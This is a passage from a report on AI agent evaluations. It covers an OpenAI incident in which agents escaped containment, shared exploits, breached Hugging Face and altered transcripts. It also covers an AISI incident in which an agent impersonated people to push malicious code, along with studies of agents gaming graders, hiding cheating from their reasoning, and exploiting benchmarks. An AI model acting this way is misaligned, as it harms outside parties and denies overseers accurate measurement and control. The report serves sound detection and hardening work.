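With a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is about 51, and the standard error rises to 9 points. The 1,000 runs give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation for the July runs, so 0.05 is only an illustration, but a single trick that spread through the message board could easily have produced a larger one. Sharing can also raise or lower the average, and wider error bars don't correct for that.

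The shared board also makes comparisons between models less reliable. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on the research model, which OpenAI describes as more capable, so a pass by GPT-5.6 Sol might have depended on the other model's discoveries. A graph of scores against reasoning budgets would have a similar flaw, because agents with larger budgets also got more help.

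The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, but discarding their runs would raise the pass rate. Most of them had tasks that no model had solved, so the discarded runs would mainly be failures. Counting all their runs as failures would be about right for the impossible tasks, but unfair to an agent that left a solvable task to work for the group.

The environment also no longer matched OpenAI's description. A score from agents that can only install packages supports a different claim from a score from agents with full internet access. In July, access varied between agents and changed as they shared discoveries, so the results fit neither case. Agents had also built easier versions of some target programs. An agent given one of these would have been attempting a different task under the same name, but METR never saw one replace an original, and OpenAI found no evidence that any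 run had used one.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of hacking ability than most benchmark passes would be. But it shows only what a large group of agents did once, not how often one agent succeeds or which model is better. Hacking tests are especially prone to this problem because a more capable agent is also more likely to get past the test's limits. Houlamy and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and colleagues, who argue that the ability a security benchmark measures can undermine the measurement.

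### The limits of METR's investigation

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what agents did afterwards on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

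METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These reviewing agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately given a misleading account. At least 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed subtler ones.

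METR's conclusion about the agents' aims therefore depends partly on an unreliable reader, but it is still well supported. The researchers could compare the transcripts with a separate copy of the messages, and both contain extensive discussion of the scoring program.

The investigation can't show how much the scores changed. METR did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, and many of the most active agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, probably before submitting anything. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement, so METR could not compare these agents with the thousands that had kept to their tasks.

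### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI discovered the problem on 19 July, after another alert, and the next day linked it to the attack on Hugging Face. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the mirror from its research containers and initially cut off all their outside network access. It has since set out longer-term changes to containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

OpenAI is moving high-risk code into virtual machines and enforcing network limits at two separate layers, so that an agent would have to defeat both. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach, and extending automated review of models' reasoning to training runs and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI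 is also training models to respect boundaries and making specific teams responsible for responding to such incidents.

OpenAI's evidence for these measures comes from tests it ran after the event. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the harness and instructions it uses for customers made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI already knew what behaviour to look for when it ran these tests, so they are weaker evidence about a new kind of escape. Evaluators also need to know how such instructions affect scores, because an agent told to be cautious may give up on a legitimate attack it could have completed, and the test would then underestimate its ability.

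OpenAI had already rebuilt the mirror once, but agents were in contact again within days. On 19 July, agents from a different research model found material that earlier agents had left on the mirror and used it to regain administrator access. Even if each of these agents started in a clean container, the shared mirror connected their runs to earlier ones. Runs are independent only if evaluators reset everything an agent can write to, including services outside the sandbox.

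None of OpenAI's four headings covers broken tasks, although OpenAI names impossible tasks as a significant cause of the incident. Better containment limits what a stuck agent can do, but the agent still has a reason to look for a way around the task.

### An evaluation with the internet left on

AISI had its own incident later that month, but no agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

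One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and followed these instructions. Separate virtual machines did not keep the runs independent, because all the agents could read and write on the same public website. A list of permitted sites would not have prevented this if it included GitHub.

The models are hard to compare because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity that one agent had begun. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35. The nine runs are not nine independent pieces of evidence about how Mythos 5 behaves, so the difference between the two models is less certain than it looks from the counts.

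In some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. In others, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Repairing the tasks would therefore probably reduce this behaviour but not eliminate it.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its simulated-network evaluations, the only ones that lacked them. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action while the agent is still running, and it will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

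## Searching agents' transcripts for shortcuts

A sandbox can leave open a shortcut that nobody has noticed, so evaluators also check afterwards what the agents did. A large evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts, far more than people can read, so a language model first flags suspicious steps, such as downloading a newer version of the software just before fixing a bug. A person or a second automated check then decides whether the agent really used a shortcut. If it did, the evaluator can count the pass as a failure, drop the run, or close the shortcut and run the task again.

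Terminal-Bench has adopted this procedure for its public leaderboard. Submitters must include the transcript of every passing attempt. A judging agent reviews every transcript, and any attempt that used a shortcut scores zero. Submitters can challenge the decision.

### CAISI's search of its old records

In late 2025 CAISI published the results of a search through transcripts it had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three models read each transcript, the run's score, the intended solution (such as the human-written fix for a bug), and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the messages that supported its view. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every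 successful one.

According to NIST, the reviewing models had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and they mistook legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for shortcuts until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. CAISI deliberately made the reviewers oversensitive at first, then refined its instructions by reading what they flagged. When the three models disagreed, CAISI checked whether a rule was unclear.

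Hamin and Edelman give these shares of runs that succeeded by cheating, all of them lower bounds:

| Benchmark | Type | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | GPT-5 found a walkthrough online and submitted the flag printed in it | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | o3 read a newer version of the function it had to fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | o4-mini switched off the check that was failing | 0.2% |
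| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | GPT-4o overloaded a server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can attack a server through a known vulnerability. The grader checks only for the intended effect, such as the server no longer responding, so any method that produces the effect earns the point. CAISI's original instructions did not require agents to use the specified vulnerability. CAISI has since added that rule, and clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

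The averages don't show how much the models differed. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for 2,490 runs in total. According to NIST, o3 accounted for both successful lookups and o4-mini for all five cases of grader gaming. Those five cases are 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's, so counting them as failures would lower its score by one percentage point and leave the other models' scores unchanged.

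Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench data tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests for at least one task, and o4-mini did so most often, eight times. The edits had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. Some agents weakened their own copy of a server's code, but the server they had to attack ran a different copy.

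An evaluator who counts attempts will therefore report a much higher rate. AISI counts attempts in its hacking evaluations, where every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating that remains in them.

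A later search of Cybench transcripts suggests that CAISI was right to call its figures lower bounds. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a system that groups similar transcripts so that an agent can investigate them together. Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, which the paper describes as about four times earlier estimates. The 3.4% figure is about 11 times CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's percentage is a share of all runs, including failed ones. If a third of CAISI's runs had succeeded, for example, its rate among successes would be 0.9%, and the factor would be about four. The runs also differed, so better detection may explain only part of the gap.

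### How HackDetect reaches a verdict

Shao and colleagues published a more formal method, HackDetect, in July 2026. One of their examples is an AutoLab task about sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order, and the agent has to find one for 16 numbers that uses as few comparisons as possible. HackDetect works through such a run in five steps:

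1. **Keep the records.** The auditor saves the task description, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output, along with a score earned without the shortcut if one exists.
2. **Establish the rules.** HackDetect works out what the agent was supposed to do, what it could use, what should have stayed hidden and how the grader awards points. Reading project files is normal when fixing a bug, for example, but reading the official fix is not.
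3. **Select evidence.** A filter picks out events, files and lines of code that might matter. It errs on the side of picking too much and doesn't decide whether anything is wrong.
4. **Judge each piece.** A language model, by default GPT-5.5, examines one piece at a time. It can open the saved files but can't run code or change the score.
5. **Check the citations.** HackDetect rejects a verdict if the events, files or grader records it cites don't exist or don't support it.

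Before calling a score misleading, the judge normally has to show that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent copies exposed answers but scores zero, the last condition isn't met. If only the grader is at fault, for example because it gives full marks to an empty submission, the judge doesn't have to show that the agent did anything.

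The sorting task's files mentioned a known network with 60 comparisons, and its construction was public. The agent submitted that network and got full marks, and the transcript contains no sign that it searched for one of its own. HackDetect therefore called the score misleading.

This verdict is debatable because the agent may have remembered a famous result. In a separate test on science questions, Shao and colleagues treated answers recalled without tools as out of scope.

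### What Shao and colleagues found in 2,385 runs

The audit covered 16 sets of runs from 15 benchmarks. The sets marked with a dagger contain only runs that the auditors had already picked out as suspicious.

| Set of runs | Audited | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified † | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro † | 130 | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% |
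| SWE-bench Multilingual † | 85 | 9.4% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 8.7% |
| Terminal-Bench † | 52 | 7.7% |
| WildClawBench † | 105 | 5.7% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0% |
| MLS-Bench Lite, Hy-Backend v1 and v2, Hy-CompanyBench, Hy-SWE Max | 820 | 0% |

The five suspicious sets don't measure how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks. HackDetect confirmed a problem in only 55 of their 478 runs, so most of what had looked suspicious was either harmless or couldn't be proven to be a problem.

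Unlike the other percentages, AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of the 36 tasks that offered a shortcut, including several that the agent solved properly without using it. It is a better measure of how often AutoLab's tasks need repair than of how often its scores mislead.

Four of the five sets without a positive result are internal test suites, as is Hy-BrowseComp Pro. The paper lists Tencent's Hunyuan team first among its affiliations, so its researchers may have been auditing benchmarks in which their company had an interest. Another, more ordinary explanation for the lack of positive results is that agents can find fewer answers online when a benchmark is unpublished.

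Frontier Science supplied 331 of the 431 positive results. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present it in *FrontierScience* as a test of expert-level scientific reasoning. One half consists of new problems in the style of the international science olympiads, and the other of research problems that scientists wrote and checked. In Shao and colleagues' runs, agents often found the paper behind a question and copied its solution.

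GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 made 480 attempts each. The 67.0% is a share of the 494 attempts that passed, so it corresponds to 34% of all 960. The correction to each model's score depends heavily on how an evaluator treats the flagged runs:

| Model | As graded | Flagged runs dropped | Flagged runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44% | 19% | 13% |

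GPT-5.5 stays ahead however the evaluator scores the flagged runs. Counting all of them as failures is probably too harsh, since the agents could presumably have solved some of those problems without the paper.

Shao and colleagues could estimate score inflation in five cases:

| Case | Inflation | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, empty submission | 1.000 | Rescoring with the validity check enforced |
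| EdgeBench, reference code moved to where a cheating check didn't look | 0.859 | Scores from EdgeBench's makers |
| EdgeBench, answers inferred from feedback | 0.835 | Scores from EdgeBench's makers |
| Causal discovery, order of variables | 0.621 | A constructed test with the order removed |
| Frontier Science, source papers | 0.447 | Runs that didn't rely on the source |

These numbers show that a shortcut can account for nearly all of a score, but they don't show how much inflation is typical. Only the WildClawBench and Frontier Science cases come from the audited runs, and people are more likely to look for a comparison score when a case already seems serious.

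The Frontier Science figure is also less certain than one from a rerun would have been. It is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403). Whether a run found a paper depended on the agent, and an agent that was good at finding papers may also have been better at using them. The gap is still large enough that access to the papers probably explains most of it.

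### Why CAISI found so much less

CAISI and Shao and colleagues searched for much the same behaviour, but CAISI's highest rate was 4.8% and Shao and colleagues' was 67.0%, on Frontier Science. The gap is partly due to how the rates were calculated. CAISI divided by all its runs, while the Frontier Science rate excludes failed runs, which roughly doubles it. Both also covered SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI found seven cases in 2,490 ordinary runs and Shao and colleagues found 23 in 106 suspicious runs. If Shao and colleagues had picked those 106 from 2,000 runs and missed no cases, their rate across all 2,000 would have been about 1%.

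The agents had also changed. CAISI's records came from models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Shao and colleagues mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 on Frontier Science. Newer models can be much more likely to take a shortcut, as Luo and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI's definition is also narrower. It counts a run only if the model exploited a gap in the task and succeeded because of it. Shao and colleagues also count unearned credit from a faulty grader, scores that are only partly inflated and, in AutoLab, shortcuts that the agent didn't use.

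Tools and benchmark design probably matter most for Frontier Science. An agent with web access can find a paper that answers the whole question, whereas a walkthrough of a hacking challenge may not exist or may not contain the flag. CAISI's SWE-bench agents also had internet access but seldom used it to find a fix. Shao and colleagues used one method and recent models throughout their audit, yet the rates ranged from zero to 67.0%. A shortcut rate applies only to the model, benchmark and tools tested, so neither audit gives a general rate at which AI agents cheat.

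### How often the reviewers are wrong

To measure HackDetect's accuracy, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. Agents had copied from the source in 38 runs, and HackDetect flagged 29 of those. It also flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer, but none of the three in which the agent had recalled it. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that involved copying, was 29/31, or 0.94. Its recall, the share of runs involving copying that it flagged, was 29/38, or 0.76.

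With these error rates, 67.0% is probably too low. Suppose HackDetect made mistakes equally often on all 494 passing runs, and let *x* be the number in which the agent really copied:

(29/38)*x* + (2/15)(494 − *x*) = 331

This gives *x* ≈ 421, or 85% of the passing runs. With only 53 labelled runs, that estimate is rough.

The precision was high largely because copying was common. When real cases are rare, even a good reviewer's flags are mostly false alarms. METR (2025) tested reviewers on MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts that includes 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. The best reviewers caught 80–90% of the bad runs while flagging 5% of the others. The bad runs included intentional underperformance as well as reward hacking, and many came from models that METR had told to misbehave, which may have made them easier to spot.

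If a reviewer catches 85% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, its flags are less reliable when shortcuts are rare. If 300 of 1,000 passing runs used a shortcut, it would flag 255 of them and 35 honest runs, so about seven in eight flags would be correct. If only 10 did, it would flag eight or nine of them and about 50 honest runs. Failing every flagged run would then reject far more honest passes than dishonest ones, which is why CAISI had people check its cases.

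HackDetect seems to raise fewer false alarms outside Frontier Science. In Frontier Science, it flagged two of the 15 runs labelled as having no copying. It flagged none of the 820 runs in the five clean sets, where the same rate would have produced about 109 flags. It also correctly classified all 21 runs in a separate labelled group from MLS-Bench, including runs in which the agent opened a hidden file but didn't use it.

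A harder test suggests that models miss many shortcuts when they have less help. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a set of 517 artificial coding transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, and three software engineers checked them. The agent games its task in one or more of 54 ways in 268 transcripts and works honestly in the other 249. The models that reviewed the transcripts weren't given the list of 54 ways.

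GPT-5.2 did best, with a macro F1 score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared transcripts in a group. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to shortcuts and honest runs, so these figures are not the share of shortcuts caught. On the whole collection, a reviewer that called every transcript honest would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result.

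When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it never flagged an honest one but missed many shortcuts. It gained 34 points when it read ten at once, more than any other model. An unusually fast program, for instance, is easier to notice beside nine ordinary ones. Meerkat also examines transcripts together, but its advantage over reading them one at a time was small for reward hacking, where one transcript often contains all the evidence.

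The results from TRACE and MALT are hard to compare because their transcripts, models and measures differ. Neither collection shows how well a reviewer would do on a new benchmark. CAISI gave its reviewers the intended solution and a list of known tricks, without which they would probably have done much worse.

### Shortcuts that look like competent work

Deshpande and colleagues report that models reviewing transcripts usually recognised edited tests and answers written for particular test cases, but rarely identified leaked information or tool misuse correctly. They also often found nothing wrong if the user in the transcript had accepted the work or the agent had openly described its weaknesses.

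*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) gives an example of a reviewer that sees a shortcut without recognising it. Agents had to match customer orders with delivery records, and their visible score was the share of orders on their list that they had marked complete. An agent could raise the score by removing difficult orders from the list, marking orders complete without doing the work, or adding and completing orders that were not part of the task. For example, an agent that has finished two of four orders scores 50%, but if it adds two more and completes them, it scores 67%.

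Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of the 14 runs in which the agent attempted removals or false completions, and flagged only one of 35 honest failures. It never flagged the extra orders, either in the first five runs or in 25 more. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but classified them as unfinished work, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

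A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as orders being removed. When Kezendirane gave it more detailed evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. It would have seemed the better reviewer from the first set of verdicts alone. This was a small study with simple agents, but it shows why evaluators should check a reviewer's explanation as well as its verdict.

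A simple program with one rule for each of the two known tricks did better than any of the models. It caught all 14 attempts and raised one false alarm. Evaluators can use such rules for familiar shortcuts and keep the models for behaviour that nobody has anticipated, although the models are least reliable at detecting it.

In other cases, even people could disagree about whether there was a shortcut. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that plays CoreWars, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. The grader ran 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and let the program keep some memory between rounds. An agent wrote a program that tried two strategies in the early rounds and then kept using the one that won more often. Shao and colleagues judged the score misleading because the program depended on facing the same opponent repeatedly, but a CoreWars player might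 call that good strategy. Reading the transcript can't settle this, because it depends on whether the task's makers wanted a program that adapts to its opponent.

A reviewer needs the benchmark's code as well as the transcript to recognise the seed search or the variable-order trick, because both shortcuts depend on how the benchmark generates its data.

### Shortcuts missing from the record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal that an agent knew it was taking a shortcut. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, since they didn't consistently admit to cheating and said it was wrong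 less than half the time.

A stronger reviewer doesn't help much if the reasoning contains no clue. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with faulty rewards took the shortcut in at least 59% of coding runs, and a reviewer that judged them by their written reasoning mostly missed it. Replacing the reviewer, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna improved the two main detection measures by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

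Reviewers can detect shortcuts more easily when they can also read an agent's actions. METR found that, on MALT, access to the agent's reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, because an agent that games a grader usually has to do it in its code. Access to the reasoning made a large difference in detecting intentional underperformance, where the submitted work may look like an honest failure.

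An answer recalled from memory may not show up in either place. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a method for detecting shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. The method is also called TRACE, but it is unrelated to the collection of coding transcripts. It cuts the model's reasoning off early and checks whether the model can already give a passing answer. If a hard problem needs almost no reasoning, the model may have used a shortcut, or it may just find the problem easy. The evaluator also needs to run the model again, so a saved transcript isn't enough.

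Some evidence of shortcuts never appears in the transcript. Terminal-Bench removed an agent from its leaderboard because its developer, OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. A reviewer who saw only the agent's messages and commands could have mistaken those solutions for the agent's own work.

Missing files can also make it hard to tell who was responsible. ForgeCode's agent led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026 with 81.8%. Stein and colleagues found that it had been reading a notes file that contained the exact answer on at least two tasks. They replaced every run that mentioned the file with one from the next-best submission that used the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, which would have ranked 14th. This may overcorrect, since many of the replaced runs could have been legitimate.

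Stein and colleagues concluded that the developers had hidden the answers in the file. Terminal-Bench, which changed those runs' scores to zero, says instead that the agent downloaded solutions from the internet and wrote them into the file. The transcripts include only parts of the files, and Stein and colleagues knew of no published copies. The passes are invalid either way, but if the developers supplied the answers, every other result they submit deserves a closer look.

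Long transcripts are hard to check even when they are complete. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. HackDetect avoids this problem by giving its judge only selected evidence, but the filter may leave out evidence of a shortcut. Agents may also tamper with the record, as some did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

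A fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it might become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, since they could have learned to avoid detection. AISI estimates how much cheating its reviewing model misses by testing it on cases that people have already found, but this can't measure how often it misses kinds of cheating that people haven't found.

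## Testing a benchmark for weaknesses before it is used

Transcript reviewers can only catch a shortcut after an agent has taken it, but an auditor can look for the same weaknesses before release by checking whether a submission that does none of the work could still score well. The quickest way to check is to run an agent that does nothing.

An agent that returns an empty response passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the records haven't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score is higher than the 35% of an agent running GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agent must have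 failed some of the tasks that required no action, presumably by making changes it should have refused.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on their study of 17 widely used benchmarks and on earlier reports of faults. Its first two parts cover task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The τ-bench refusal tasks lack it because an agent can pass them without knowing any ticket rules. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the task is complete. A coding task lacks it if its tests accept a wrong repair. Breaking either condition can also lower scores, for example when a task is impossible or a grader rejects correct work.

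Under the checklist, benchmark makers should clear out data left by the previous task, keep reference answers away from the agent, and write a program that solves each task to prove the task can be done. They should also look into odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, those may have a shortcut. The third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether the makers disclose the flaws they couldn't remove and estimate their effect.

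Of ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. These are some of the errors they measured:

| Benchmark | Misplaced trust | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counted as a proper refusal | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | A password was supposed to protect tests that the agent could replace | Up to 100% without solving a task |
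| KernelBench | Test inputs varied in value but never in shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The grader relied on live websites whose layout later changed | 28 points too low |

The first two figures show what an agent could gain by doing nothing or by tampering, while the last two come from real submissions. KernelBench tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics processors, and Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that a Sakana AI system had produced for it. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the checklist, Kang says 31% of the programs KernelBench had accepted as correct were wrong.

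The checklist also helped to fix CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on web servers, during its development. For one kind of database attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the server's log without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. For another kind, agents suspiciously passed in every trial run. They could connect directly to a server that they should have reached only by attacking the web application, and success rates fell by 10% once the developers blocked that connection.

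Newer benchmarks have started to use the checklist in their design. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a machine-learning benchmark in which a separate agent computes every score on hidden data. The paper also discloses that the benchmark still lacks a comparison with human researchers.

Checking thousands of tasks by hand takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have begun to use language models for this work. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that its creators confirmed, even though experts had reviewed the benchmark several times. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. An audit of 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

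*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar tool to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the tool reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This suggests that many faults make agents look worse than they are, although the tool may also have flagged tasks that were just hard. It found 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed independently, so a benchmark that passes such a check may still have faults.

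### BenchJack and its eight classes of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack. After listing a benchmark's suspected flaws, BenchJack directs a coding agent to build a working exploit that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. It does this because anyone can check a score, while deciding whether a reported flaw is real takes an expert.

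The researchers reviewed past incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What the benchmark wrongly trusts |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Files and programs in an environment that the agent shares with the grader |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent not to open reference answers within its reach |
| Remote code execution | Text from the agent, which the grader runs as code |
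| Prompt injection | A judging model not to follow instructions hidden in the agent's answer |
| Weak string matching | The presence of expected words as proof of a correct answer |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | An easier condition, such as a correctly formatted file, as proof of success |
| Trusting untrusted output | Test results or score files that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent with access that the task doesn't require |

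The classes overlap, and flaws can combine. Unneeded internet access may be harmless until somebody posts the answers online.

Wang and colleagues turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who want to do the audit themselves. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, judging models, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions. One question is whether the grader silently leaves crashed tasks out of the total, which would raise the percentage solved. Another is whether an agent that returns empty responses scores above zero on any task. A seventh group covers test attacks on the whole benchmark before release. For every input the grader reads, the reviewer should ask what would happen if the agent controlled it.

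BenchJack works in three stages. During reconnaissance, it finds the grading code and task files and maps every point where the agent's work reaches the grader. It then scans for the eight classes of flaw, using a language model and conventional code-analysis tools, and records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it builds an exploit and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible.

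The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program and use only information and actions available to an agent during the test. But BenchJack reads the benchmark's code beforehand, so it has more information about the grader than most agents do.

It audited ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, it achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection on which it passed fewer than 90% of the tasks. The number of flaws is a poor measure of how many tasks are exposed, because most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and one flaw in the shared grading code could expose them all, while fifty single-task flaws could expose at most 50.

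### Why one repair is rarely enough

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack found new exploits in the repaired versions. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

Many of the failed repairs were to benchmarks where the agent and the grader share an environment. Suppose the grader runs its tests in the container where the agent has been working. A maintainer might add a program that checks whether the test files have changed. But that program also runs in the container, using software the agent could have altered, and it saves its result where the agent's code may be able to change it. A second program that checks the first would have the same problem. The maintainer has to redesign the benchmark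 so that the grader doesn't rely on anything the agent controls.

The researchers continued with four benchmarks they considered better designed: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Choosing these four made a good result more likely. The distinction between good and bad designs also isn't clear-cut, since BenchJack had traced its first exploit of SWE-bench Pro partly to an isolation failure.

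An attack success rate of zero shows only that the attacker tested found no more exploits. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack KernelBench's grader and another repair it. When the attacker couldn't read the grader's code, it gave up after two rounds and the grader appeared secure. But a stronger model given descriptions of publicly known exploits still succeeded in 52% of its attacks. When the original attacker could read the code and repairs were shared across tasks, the stronger model's success rate fell to zero.

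*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares repairing a grader repeatedly with repairing it once, thoroughly, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Grading already ran in a separate sandbox, but Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 96% of its attacks when it could read the grader's code. A single repair informed by up to 15 successful attacks lowered that rate to 83%, while up to 15 rounds of repair, with a fresh attack after each, lowered it to 63%. When Opus 5 could not read the code, the repeated repairs lowered its success rate from 30% to 12%. The repairs therefore offer much less protection if the grader is public, as it often is for open benchmarks.

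### Repairs that reject honest work

A grader that rejects every submission can't be exploited, but it is useless. Zhong and colleagues accidentally produced one when their repair agent tested its changes to KernelBench only against a reference solution, which didn't use the standard method for submitting custom code. The final grader blocked that method along with every attack, so every honest submission failed. After the repair agent relaxed two of the new restrictions, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest submissions passed and the attacks still failed.

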